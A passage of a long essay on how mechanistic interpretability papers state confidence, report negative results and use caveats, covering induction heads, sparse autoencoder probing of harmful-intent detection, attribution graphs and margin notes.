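The table still states the team's confidence more clearly than the prose around it. In the introduction, the results are "only the beginnings of evidence". A few pages later, the arguments together make "a relatively strong, though not conclusive, case". A reader can't tell from these phrases how confident the team was, but the table gives one level of confidence for each claim, and the tables behind it show where that level came from.

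Olsson and colleagues defended their norm of reporting inconclusive evidence by arguing that other researchers could build on that evidence and that indirect evidence is likely to be common in interpretability. The norm works best if somebody later runs the missing experiments.

### Ablations in larger models

Several groups later tested the role of induction heads in in-context learning. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Removing even a few cut few-shot performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, close to guessing. On ordinary language tasks, the models lost most of the benefit of examples. These results looked like the causal evidence the 2022 table had lacked.

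But function-vector heads complicate the result. These heads seem to carry a summary of the task, such as "give the capital". Todd and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), looked for the heads in GPT-J that do most to cause correct few-shot answers, and some of those they found didn't behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens. To score a head, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer shows the task. They then insert the head's average output from intact prompts and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.

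Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of each kind hardly overlapped, but heads of one kind usually scored above about 90% of all heads on the measure for the other kind. Removing the best induction heads is therefore likely to remove some function-vector ability too.

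To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, few-shot accuracy fell about as much as when they removed random heads. When they removed function-vector heads and kept the induction heads, accuracy still fell a lot. Some of the damage that Crosbie and Shutova attributed to induction heads may well have come from the overlap between the two kinds of head.

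Yin and Steinhardt found roughly the reverse on the loss measure, which is the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap shrank as models grew. So which heads matter more depends on the definition of in-context learning, though Olsson and colleagues expected the two definitions to go together.

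Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, offer a good explanation of why. They trained a one-billion-parameter model as usual, then trained another with a loss that left out any token it could have predicted by copying from earlier in the text, about 32% of the total. The second model's accuracy on repeated random strings was 66% lower than the first model's, and only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% on the test of whether a head attends to the right token, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

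The second model still learned few-shot tasks. Over 34 tasks of the "Egypt: Cairo" type, it averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When the team left out examples that happened to contain the correct answer, the second model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Both models acquired the ability at about the same point in training. The main comparison used one run of each model, but two further pairs of runs and a check at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. Copying was weaker in the second model but not absent, so the experiment doesn't show that few-shot learning can happen without any induction heads.

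It does show how the timing argument could mislead. Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy starts to rise around when induction heads appear, and they speculated that induction heads help models learn the function-vector mechanism. When Şahin and colleagues suppressed most of the copying, the sudden jump disappeared, but few-shot ability and function-vector heads still developed.

They also recomputed the loss measure using only tokens that copying can't predict. On these, even the ordinary model showed no sudden jump. The original score therefore mostly reflects how well a model copies repeated text. If that's right, it is not very surprising that induction heads account for much of the score, because researchers identify them by their copying.

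### How the grades have held up

Some claims graded "Medium" can be expected to turn out false, so a false claim doesn't by itself make the grade wrong. Each verdict below depends on whether a reader who relied on the grade would have formed roughly the right expectation. The last column applies the grades to few-shot learning, which many readers have in mind, although Olsson and colleagues did not choose it as their measure.

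| Claim | Grade in 2022 | On the loss measure | On few-shot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some, small attention-only | Strong, Causal | About right | Little tested |
| Majority, small attention-only | Strong, Causal | About right | Little tested |
| Some, small with MLPs | Strong, Causal | About right, with one contrary result | About right |
| Majority, small with MLPs | Medium, Causal | Too high | Probably too high |
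| Some, large | Medium, Correlational & Mechanistic | Too low | About right |
| Majority, large | Medium, Correlational | About right, in hindsight | Too high |

For attention-only models, the original evidence is still the best. Without MLPs, the heads' contributions to a prediction nearly add up, so removing one head is a fair way to measure its share. However, "majority" is less precise than it sounds, because removing most of the other heads *raised* the in-context learning score, according to the paper's footnotes. This was apparently because removing them damaged ordinary prediction and left more room for context to improve it.

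There is good evidence that induction heads have some effect in small models with MLPs. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, and always at least one. Scores on few-shot tasks fell by 22.6% in their ordinary 130-million-parameter model. Removing the same number of random heads raised scores by 17%, so the measurement is noisy. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that removing a single head had significant effects on a copying task in three models, and weak or non-significant effects in the GPT-2 family.

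The claim that induction heads account for most of the effect is harder to defend. In models below 160 million parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads changed the loss measure no more than removing random ones. This directly conflicts with the 2022 ablations, although Yin and Steinhardt spared the function-vector heads and the original team didn't. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the MLP layer beside the top induction head did damage at least comparable to removing the head itself, and considerably more in the smallest model (2.16 against 1.41). Removing a whole MLP layer is a much larger intervention than removing one head, so this doesn't prove that the MLP matters more, but it is a reason not to credit attention with most of the effect.

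For large models, the "some" grade was too cautious on the loss measure. Olsson and colleagues called the argument from the mechanism "very strong" for models of every size, then graded it "Medium" for large ones. A head that copies repeated text must help when text repeats, and text repeats constantly in real documents. The evidence on few-shot tasks is more mixed. Sabry and Belz measured a drop of 19.5% when they removed induction heads from their ordinary one-billion-parameter model, against 4% for random heads. But they chose the induction heads by induction score alone, so they may have removed some function-vector ability as well.

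The strength of the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models depends almost entirely on how in-context learning is defined. Yin and Steinhardt give strong evidence against the claim for few-shot tasks. On the loss measure, the claim has held up better than the 2022 evidence justified, though partly because copying improves results on that measure. Nobody seems to have measured the induction heads' full share of in-context learning, by the loss measure, in a model with billions of parameters.

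Other experiments fit the idea that induction heads mainly copy and need help to do more. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models a separate component for copying. On one test, the rest of the network contained 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and the models with the separate component copied better. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found another group of heads that work out the hidden structure of a sequence. Removing those heads made the induction heads worse at learning from context, so some of what induction heads achieve depends on these other heads.

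Anthropic's later work hasn't settled the matter. In the September 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee reported that an English text and its French translation activate more of the same features when the texts are longer. To check whether this was an artefact of length, they compared the first and last sentences of paired paragraphs and found that the last sentences shared more features. Unrelated sentences showed the opposite pattern. They concluded that the model builds a richer understanding as it reads. Their note has "in-context learning" in its heading, but it is about features rather than which heads produce them, so it doesn't change any of the grades.

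### A return to verbal hedges

The graded table doesn't seem to have become standard on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where later papers mostly state their confidence in sentences. The Thread describes an October 2025 paper on introspection with the words "We find evidence that", which doesn't specify the amount or kind of evidence. In July 2025, Olah restated the induction head in terms of features for Anthropic's informal notes, leaving out the grades and the hypothesis about in-context learning.

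*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* illustrates the strengths of verbal hedges. It argues that language models have a small set of internal representations they can report on and reason with, somewhat like the contents of human conscious access. In one experiment, the researchers told a model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. Their method for reading the model's internal state showed the word "damn" in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the same model before it was trained to be an assistant.

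They suggested that the model was registering its failure to suppress the thought, but called this "more speculative than the two preceding" interpretations. They explained that the word might be a response to the instruction itself, and that they hadn't shown that the failure caused it. Readers could have found a table cell reading "Weak, Correlational" more quickly, but they couldn't have learned from it which experiment to run next.

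However, "more speculative" is a comparison, so readers have to work out how speculative the other two interpretations were. The hedge about scope is also far from the claim it limits. The researchers write that they "do not claim" that language models reproduce the full architecture that the theory ascribes to the brain, yet the title says without qualification that the representations form a global workspace. People who cite the paper will have to repeat the title but can leave out the disclaimer.

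Some outsiders have adopted grading. Yin and Steinhardt list their five findings in a table, with a tick for those their experiments show directly and a wavy line for conjecture. They tick the claim that removing function-vector heads does more harm to few-shot accuracy, and put a wavy line beside the claim that these heads perform more abstract computations. This two-level scheme is cruder than the 2022 one, but its levels are easier to tell apart than "Medium" and "Strong".

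### What later papers repeat

Hedges help later readers only if other authors repeat them. The clearest failure to do so is in a 2025 paper. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* states that Olsson and colleagues showed that ablating induction heads "wipes out most in-context learning". That is a fair description of the small attention-only models, but it omits model size, which separates the best-supported column of the table from the one with no ablations.

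Other authors describe the evidence more cautiously. Şahin and colleagues write that the 2022 team "hypothesized" that induction circuits drive a wide range of abilities. Sabry and Belz say that earlier work "linked" induction heads to in-context learning on pattern-matching tasks. *Copy-Paste Language Models* cites the 2022 paper only for its safest claim, which is about what induction heads do when they copy.

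Even careful readers were less likely to preserve qualifications about scope and definition. Yin and Steinhardt describe the 2022 paper as a study of attention-only models with one to three layers, although it covered models with up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They also cite it for the view that induction heads are the key mechanism of few-shot learning, but explain two pages later that it used a different measure. None of these papers repeats a grade from the six-cell table, which is harder to fit into a sentence about someone else's work than the word "hypothesized".

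A handful of papers can't show how often this happens. A related 2025 study by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the originals did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of an overly broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people. Newer models may do better. The study measured whether summaries dropped limits on scope, for example by turning a result about one group of patients into a result about patients in general. It didn't measure whether they dropped evidence grades, but scope is also what citations of the induction-head paper most often got wrong.

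### Whether hedging protects authors from refutation

A sceptic could say that this caution mainly benefits the authors. No experiment can disprove the claim that induction heads "might" be responsible for most in-context learning, so the authors get the credit if the hypothesis succeeds and can point to the word "might" if it fails. The 2022 paper is somewhat open to this charge, because its title and main hypothesis attracted attention that "preliminary and indirect evidence" on a narrower subject might not have.

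Grades are a partial answer because they can be shown to be wrong. "Strong, Causal" would be a mistake if other researchers repeated the ablations in small models and found no effect, and Yin and Steinhardt's result for models below 160 million parameters comes fairly close to that. Readers can also see which experiment is missing, because both cells for large models are blank in the table for the ablation argument. It is unclear whether the blanks prompted anyone to run it.

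The reply works better for the "Causal" or "Correlational" half of each grade than for the "Medium" or "Strong" half. "Causal" and "Correlational" have fairly definite meanings, and a reader can check whether the researchers intervened on anything. Olsson and colleagues never said what separates "Medium" from "Strong", so they could defend almost any choice between the two. A forecast would have been much easier to prove wrong. For example, they could have said they were 70% confident that removing every induction head from the 13-billion-parameter model would cut its score by more than half.

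The table also omitted some of the uncertainty. All six cells depend on the assumption that the loss at token 500 compared with token 50 is a good measure of in-context learning. The team discussed this choice in the text and tried other token positions, but never graded it. Later experiments have weakened this part of the argument most.

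## Open questions, failures and negative results

An evidence grade covers a claim that the authors are making. Authors also print what they couldn't do, couldn't explain or got wrong, and readers tend to call all of it "limitations". It is worth being more precise, because some of these admissions count against a paper's claims and others don't. Suppose the team studying head 3.7, the attention head that may help a small model close brackets, has finished its experiments. Its paper could contain any of the following:

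- A limitation is a boundary on what the study covered. "We tested the head only on Python code."
- An open question is something the authors would like to know and haven't yet tried to settle. "Does the head also close quotation marks?"
- An unexplained observation is something they saw and can't account for. "The head also attends to semicolons, and we don't know why."
- A failed attempt is work that produced no answer. "We spent three weeks trying to read the head's method off its weights, and gave up."
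- A negative result is a test that the method or hypothesis failed. "We switched the head off, and the model closed just as many brackets."

Authors lose almost nothing by printing open questions, which can even advertise their next paper, although a rival may get there first. Admitting limitations also does little harm, since any competent reader would notice that all the code was Python, and some conferences require a limitations section. The semicolons are more awkward to report, because they may be the first sign that the head does something else. Reporting the three lost weeks makes the method look weak, and the last admission could force the authors to give up the paper's main claim.

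The admissions that are harder to make are usually also more useful. Readers who know about the Python code know where to be careful, a student might take up the question about quotation marks, and a sceptic could start with the semicolons. Reporting the failed attempt could save another team three weeks, but the failure is ambiguous because someone more skilful might have succeeded. Only the negative result should make everyone less confident that the head closes brackets, so a paper can contain pages of admissions without any that count against its claims.

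### A score that hardly changed

The in-context learning score barely changed with a model's size, a result the induction-heads paper lists among its "Unexplained Curiosities". Olsson and colleagues first checked whether their choice of tokens 50 and 500 caused this. They measured the improvement from various starting points to the last token of the context, number 8,192, and the models still differed only slightly.

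Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but most of their advantage appears within the first ten tokens, perhaps because they have learned more about the world and rely less on the text. After that, all the models improve by roughly the same amount. The score measures improvement only from token 50 onward, so it misses most of the large models' advantage.

Here too, the loss is logarithmic, so the score measures the proportional change in probability. A large model whose probability for the right token rises from 10% to 15% scores 0.4, as in the earlier example. A small model that goes from 2% to 3% gets the same score because its probability also grew by half, even though the large model is five times as confident in the right token.

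Olsson and colleagues wrote that this made the result "strange" rather than "shocking", since they still couldn't say why the later improvement should be the same size. Şahin and colleagues' finding that the score mostly reflects copying suggests a reason. If a two-layer model copies repeated text about as well as a huge one, both should gain about the same amount from it. This explanation is a guess until someone measures how well the original 34 models copied. If it's right, the strange result was an early sign of a problem with the score, on which every grade in the paper depended. Olsson and colleagues tested whether they had picked the wrong tokens, but not whether the score mainly measured copying.

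Another curiosity that Olsson and colleagues reported is that the loss falls more slowly for small models than for large ones before the jump in in-context learning, and faster afterwards. They then remarked that it isn't surprising for small models to learn more quickly early in training, which seems to be the reverse of what they had just reported. Slips like this are probably easier to miss in a passage that supports no claim.

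### A "major weakness" and its successors

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues mostly studied models without MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights, excluding its vocabulary tables. They explained that attention heads raise problems that earlier work on image models hadn't faced, and that studying them alone allowed a more elegant treatment. They also admitted that they had "simply had much less success" with MLP layers, called this "a major weakness of our work" and said they planned to address it. Reporting the failed attempt was much more informative than stating only the limitation, because readers would otherwise have taken the missing layers for a simplification and might have assumed that somebody could add them back without much trouble.

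Six months later, many of the same people tried to fix the problem by changing the network. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) replaced the activation function, the rule that converts a neuron's total into its output. The new function multiplies each total by its softmax share. Softmax divides 1 among the layer's neurons and gives far bigger shares to bigger totals. In a layer of two neurons with totals of 4 and 1, the outputs would be about 3.8 and 0.05. If four neurons each had a total of 1, each would output only 0.25. A signal spread thinly over many neurons mostly disappears, which should push the network towards giving each feature its own neuron.

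The team tested this with randomised, blinded experiments and found that a significantly larger fraction of neurons was easy to understand. However, the new function alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller, according to passages quoted in a forum summary, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*. The team recovered the lost performance by rescaling the layer's outputs. But rescaling can also make faint signals strong again, and the team came to believe that it may let superposition be "smuggled through" in the smaller activations.

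The neurons passed their test, but the evidence was against the larger hope that a modest design change would get rid of superposition. *Softmax Linear Units* reports both findings in its abstract, along with a warning that the method may make some features clearer by hiding others, so people who read only the abstract still learn about the problem.

Researchers then returned to ordinary networks and studied them with sparse autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues named larger models as a key direction for future work, and Anthropic's team scaled the method from one layer to eight, and later to Claude 3 Sonnet. By March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had replaced the MLP neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, with 30 million features (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025).

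In a little over three years, the team went from studying attention without MLP layers to studying MLP layers with little account of attention. The 2025 method fixes each head's attention pattern to the one in the original model, so it can't explain why a head attends where it does. Anthropic published an update on its study of attention the following month. The MLP layers are also only partly understood, because the 30 million features reproduce the original activations imperfectly and the difference can't be interpreted.

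### The open questions of *Toy Models of Superposition*

"Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) ends with a long list of open questions, some much easier to take up than others. One is whether models can make effective use of nonlinear representations. The researchers suspected not, and suggested training networks with several layers to squeeze random data through a very narrow bottleneck, then looking at what the networks do. That experiment is specific enough for a student to start right away. It is hard to see what would count as an answer to another of their questions, "Are we measuring the maximally principled things?"

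Researchers took up several of the questions. Tom McGrath, an outside researcher, used a comment on the paper to make progress on one about exact mathematical solutions. Joshua Engels and colleagues found a circular representation of the weekdays, which bears on the question about nonlinear representations, though Olah reads it as a two-dimensional feature rather than a nonlinear one. Another question was how many features to expect in superposition. The team had warned that anyone extracting features from an ordinary network would face this problem, because they could no longer assume one feature per neuron. Leask and colleagues ran into it two years later, when SAEs of different sizes produced different sets of features and none looked complete.

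The basic question of whether there is a statistical test for superposition is still open. Researchers were still arguing in 2026 about how much superposition real language models contain, so evidently no test is accepted by everyone. Bricken and colleagues' question of whether features are really the units of the network was also unresolved when Anthropic's team reported on its later work. The team had again found interpretable features, but no clear evidence that these were the true ones or that it had found them all.

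A problem can also matter much more to a team than its papers suggest. When features share neurons, some of the weights between them reflect only the sharing, and these are called interference weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) wrote that they had discussed the idea only briefly before, but now thought it central to explaining a model's behaviour in general instead of on one prompt at a time. They added that avoiding interference weights had been their "primary motivation" for studying single prompts, the team's main method.

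Anthropic's researchers did much of this follow-up work themselves. They would presumably have worked on MLP layers even without publishing the admission, so their work shows that the questions were sincere but is weak evidence that publishing them led anyone to work on them. Leask and Engels are more likely to have been prompted by the published questions, though both also had later papers to respond to.

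### Google DeepMind's negative results

Once sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had become the main method for dealing with superposition, researchers had a lot to lose by publishing a negative result about them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published one in March 2025, after the team had worked extensively on SAEs. They released it as informal notes that they didn't think would make a good paper.

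Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an SAE against, so they looked for a practical task where SAEs ought to help. They chose to detect harmful intent in messages to Gemma 2 9B, a chat model, including messages with jailbreaks (text meant to get round a model's refusals). They cared most about performance out of distribution, on kinds of message that were not in the detector's training data.

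The baseline was a linear probe, which classifies a message as harmful if a weighted sum of a layer's activations is high enough. The weights are learned from labelled examples. The competing detectors worked the same way but could use only one or a few SAE features. Smith and colleagues expected these sparse probes to generalise better. If harmful intent is a simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, a probe limited to those concepts is less likely to pick up accidental cues.

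The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset, harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset, and four jailbreaks. The out-of-distribution test had 3,850 prompts from other datasets and two new jailbreaks. Both sets also included harmless prompts made to look harmful. For example, some training prompts quoted a dangerous request and asked only how many words it contained, while some test prompts asked for the request to be repeated in capitals.

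The team scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new kinds. A single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features fit it and also did well on fresh prompts of familiar kinds, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on new kinds. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

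The team also trained ordinary linear probes, which weren't limited to a few features, on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These probes did about 0.002 worse than the baseline on familiar prompts, but 0.048 worse on new ones, or 0.039 worse with the chat-trained SAEs. The SAEs must therefore have discarded some information needed for the task.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. An early version of the sparse probe relied on a feature that seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and similar cues before the final comparison. They noted that this was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe also benefited from the cleaning and might otherwise have learned the same false cues.

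#### The decision and the replies

The team lowered the priority of fundamental research on SAEs and chose to explore other subjects, such as what changes between two versions of a model. They still thought SAEs were useful for exploring unexpected behaviour and did not give up on them, but they speculated that the field had invested too much in the method. They called their own results "disheartening" but not enough on their own to justify the change, and they also relied on other groups' negative results on probing, unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) and steering (changing its behaviour by editing its activations).

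The probing study among these was *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). SAEs at first seemed good at spotting false cues and poor-quality data, but simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results. In a forum post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team said it was "initially tricked" by promising results that disappeared once it found a strong baseline. It also called its results "substantially more negative" than those it had posted a few months earlier. This is good evidence, but it isn't fully independent of DeepMind's, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies.

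Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to the interpretation, arguing that even a perfect SAE, with clear features and nothing missing, might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. The experiment tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on a few understandable concepts. If it does not, the failure counts against interpretability more broadly. Marks thought a fairer test would let people read the features and exclude those that looked irrelevant.

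Another reader pointed out that an SAE's features are nearly linear functions of the activations, so a sparse probe can learn only some of what a linear probe can. The model's own concept of harmful intent might also differ slightly from the definition used to label the data. This reader suggested testing whether SAEs help predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse.

One of the DeepMind authors replied that the large update had come from all the evidence together, and that the team disagreed about how much this experiment should count. If SAEs are supposed to be practical tools, they should work on tasks people care about. Marks accepted that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's features should now be much less optimistic.

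Marks seems right about the sparse probes. Smith and colleagues had conceded in the report that they were now unsure whether even an ideal SAE should do better in that comparison. The same objection doesn't apply to the reconstruction test, which shows directly that information was lost. But that result covers only one task and one layer of one model, so the decision needed the other evidence.

The exchange shows that readers can build on a negative result when the authors describe the test in full. Marks could identify the assumption that failed, and other researchers could design a more direct experiment. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites the growing number of negative results as its motivation and uses artificial data in which the true features are known. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the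 variation in the data. Publishing negative results did not obviously hurt the DeepMind team. A LessWrong curator picked out their post for special attention, partly because it reported such results.

### One prompt in four

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* mostly reports successes, and opens with a warning about them. Its method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led a model to its answer on a single prompt. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". The graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another directly from Dallas to Austin. To check the longer path, the team suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

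Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They called the published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample" and noted that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They warned that some of their follow-up experiments were bound to agree with the graph because of how the intervention works, so they put most weight on changes in the model's answers. They wrote that finding nothing wrong with a model using this method would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

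These admissions are unusually frank, and the figure of one quarter is the most valuable because it is quantitative. But it covers only the prompts the team happened to try, and the team decided what counted as satisfying. It doesn't measure how well the method would work on prompts from ordinary users.

In a study of rhyming poems, Lindsey and colleagues found that a model given a first line ending in "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the next line. When they suppressed its preferred word, it wrote towards the other. They found such planned words in about half the poems they looked at, and offered two explanations for the rest: their tool may lack the features for some words, or the model may not always plan. The other half are failures to detect planning if the first explanation is right, but negative results that limit the claim about planning if the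 second is. The experiments described don't distinguish between the two.

### Selected examples

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent review of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), says that papers often report carefully selected examples, or tasks on which a method does well, and may leave out negative results, failures and coverage figures. It lists this under "Cherry-picking". The review doesn't count how many papers do this, so the complaint is an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

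Circuits-style papers often have long limitations sections, but their choice of examples can still mislead readers, even without any dishonesty. The limitations sections usually describe failures in general terms, while the examples show successes in detail. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as existence proofs, for which one good case is enough. Yet they also write in their introduction that the model "routinely" works through several steps internally, which is a claim about frequency that hand-picked cases can't support.

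Selected examples can mislead readers about a model even if every example is correct. Suppose a model handles 30 of 100 prompts by a simple chain of steps and the other 70 by many small, interacting effects. The method gives readable graphs for 26 prompts, 24 of them simple cases and 2 of them complicated ones. Someone who sees only those graphs will conclude that the model nearly always works in simple chains, when it does so on only 30% of the prompts. Follow-up experiments on the 26 prompts wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the graphs are correct for those prompts.

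Barez and colleagues suggest reporting "behavioural coverage", the share of inputs on which removing the proposed components changes the behaviour by at least some minimum amount. If switching off head 3.7 changed the probability of a closing bracket by at least five percentage points in 620 of 1,000 passages, its coverage would be 62%. This figure is useful, but authors could still inflate it because they choose the minimum. The formula also ignores the direction of the change, so a passage where the model does better without the head still counts as covered. Authors would need to report the two directions separately and draw the passages at random.

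A team studying attribution graphs could draw 100 prompts at random from a stated source, write down beforehand what counts as a successful explanation, and report all 100. If 25 succeeded, the true success rate for such prompts would probably be between about 17% and 35%, and readers could also see what the failures looked like. In the poem study, a random sample would give a proper estimate of how often planned words turn up, but the team would need another experiment to find out why they are sometimes missing.

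Random sampling misses some failures because authors can report only those they notice. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) tested an AI evaluator that reads the write-ups of interpretability studies and runs their code. More than 90% of the tasks had at least one reproducibility failure. The evaluator found 67 of the 87 problems human reviewers had identified, and 51 they had missed. AI agents produced some of the studies, so the rate for published papers may be quite different, but parts of the human-written code also failed to run.

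Anthropic's team used randomised, blinded tests for *Softmax Linear Units* in 2022. Three years later, Lindsey and colleagues said their case studies had revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed, but noted that they had neither preregistered their hypotheses nor made a blinded comparison. One likely reason is that a researcher can look at a neuron quickly, while an attribution graph usually takes an hour or two to understand when the method works, and longer to validate. A random sample of 100 prompts might therefore take one person a month or two. That is a lot of work for a student, but not for a team of 27 authors.

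## Margin notes, printed comments and corrections

Adding a few lines of text to a finished paper takes almost no effort, whereas drawing a hundred prompts at random takes a team a month or two. Authors can put a note beside a sentence, print another researcher's comment below the last section, or add a correction a year later without rewriting the argument. Whether these additions help depends on what they contain and who reads them.

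### Notes in the margin

Margin notes long predate web pages. The Geneva Bible of 1560 had printed notes in its margins, some explaining a word and others arguing for a doctrine, and Edward Tufte's books on displaying data put remarks next to the sentences they concern. Notes printed on paper are always visible. On Distill and the Transformer Circuits Thread, some notes also sit beside the text, but others open only when a reader points at a small raised number.

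The induction-heads paper has 31 numbered notes. Olsson and colleagues used them for several purposes, and sorting each note by its main one gives these counts:

| What the note does | Notes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explains a method or adds a reason | 11 | Why an induction head needs help from an earlier head |
| Qualifies a claim or its evidence | 8 | A passage from *Harry Potter* is only one anecdote |
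| Gives a technical exception | 6 | Some induction heads match several preceding tokens |
| Defines a term | 3 | How "metalearning" differs from in-context learning |
| Credits earlier work | 2 | A way of encoding position, similar to one by Press and colleagues |
| Points to a later section | 1 | Other odd things happen in the same period of training |

A few notes could go in a different row, but most are clearly there to help the reader. One explains that literal copying is a special case of translation, from English into English. The paper's argument doesn't depend on this note.

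Putting most of the eight caveats in the margin does little harm, since any careful reader would realise that one passage of *Harry Potter* is an anecdote. The most important caveat concerns the training data. In the main text, Olsson and colleagues write that they trained some small models on a different dataset and saw the same sudden jump in in-context learning. The note adds that, apart from this experiment, all the models were trained on the same tokens in the same order.

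That affects how much evidence the number of models provides. The timing argument assumes that induction heads and in-context learning would be very unlikely to appear together in so many models by chance. Thirty matching jumps would be close to thirty separate observations if each model had been trained on different text. But if all the models were trained on the same text, one unusual stretch, such as a run of very repetitive documents, might have caused both changes in every model at once.

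The paper's results support a decent reply. One-layer models trained on the same text never made the jump, and two-layer models with the altered architecture made it earlier, so the text alone can't have determined when the jump happened. The caveat should have been in the paper's list of three confounds, a few paragraphs later, along with this reply. Instead, a reader who doesn't open the note won't come across the shared data order until the description of the models, after all six arguments.

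A note can reasonably stay in the margin if the main text wouldn't mislead a reader who skips it. The remark about translation meets this standard, but the note on data order doesn't, and neither does the note about how a head divides its attention, which sits beside the skip-trigram claim.

The last of the 31 notes is a borderline case. The team scored how strongly a head copies by running it on random tokens, and they admit in the note that they mistakenly left out the token that marks the start of a text. They had included it in their test for prefix matching (whether a head looks back to the right place), because some genuine heads got oddly low scores without it. The copying score is half of the paper's definition of an induction head. The scores agreed well with a separate measure taken from the weights of small models, so the mistake may not matter much, but Olsson and colleagues didn't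 estimate its effect.

### Whether anyone opens them

The best figures on how often readers open notes come from Wikipedia, where most notes give sources instead of explanations. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues logged how readers of the English edition used its notes over four weeks in 2019 (*Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, 2020). On desktop computers, readers held the cursor over at least one note for more than a second in 1.4% of page views. They clicked through to a source in 0.56% of page views on desktop and 0.13% on phones. The average click rate was 0.27% for long articles and 0.68% for short ones.

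Readers with more at stake look at citations more often. Maggio, Steinberg and colleagues, in *Reader engagement with medical content on Wikipedia*, counted one pause over a link for every 42.7 desktop views of a medical article and one for every 92.6 views elsewhere on the site. They suggest that these readers, some of them health professionals, want to see what kind of evidence supports a statement. One would hope for roughly the same attitude in readers of a technical paper, but even the medical readers rarely paused over a link.

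Readers of circuits papers probably open notes far more often than Wikipedia readers do, because they are studying a paper rather than looking up a fact. But even if they were thirty times as likely as Wikipedia's desktop readers to open a note, more than half would still open none, so authors could not rely on notes being read. These rates also count readers who open any note, whereas a caveat is seen only by those who open the note containing it.

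Olsson and colleagues also released the paper as a PDF, but near the top they recommend reading the web version instead. This is reasonable, because the web diagrams let a reader point at a word and see where a head attends, while the PDF has only still pictures. The PDF also collects all 31 notes in a list near the end. One of them qualifies the definition of an induction head, which appears dozens of pages earlier. This layout is worse for someone reading straight through, but arguably better for a sceptic, who can pick out the caveats in a few minutes.

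Margin notes mainly make papers easier to read. They let authors keep a sentence short without making it false, and they let experts skip explanations that beginners need. They help with checking only when the reader is already looking for problems.

### Comments and replications

The Transformer Circuits Thread took the idea of printing comments from Distill, which had tried it in 2019 with a paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues on adversarial examples. These are images altered so slightly that people don't notice, but a classifier gets them wrong. They trained a new classifier on altered images with labels that looked wrong to people, and it still worked on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the alterations contain patterns that people can't see but that really do predict the label.

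*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six comments published in Distill, each with a reply. The journal invited commenters who were already working on the original paper's results or were experts in the subject. Some spent weeks on new experiments. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, independently reproduced the main experiment.

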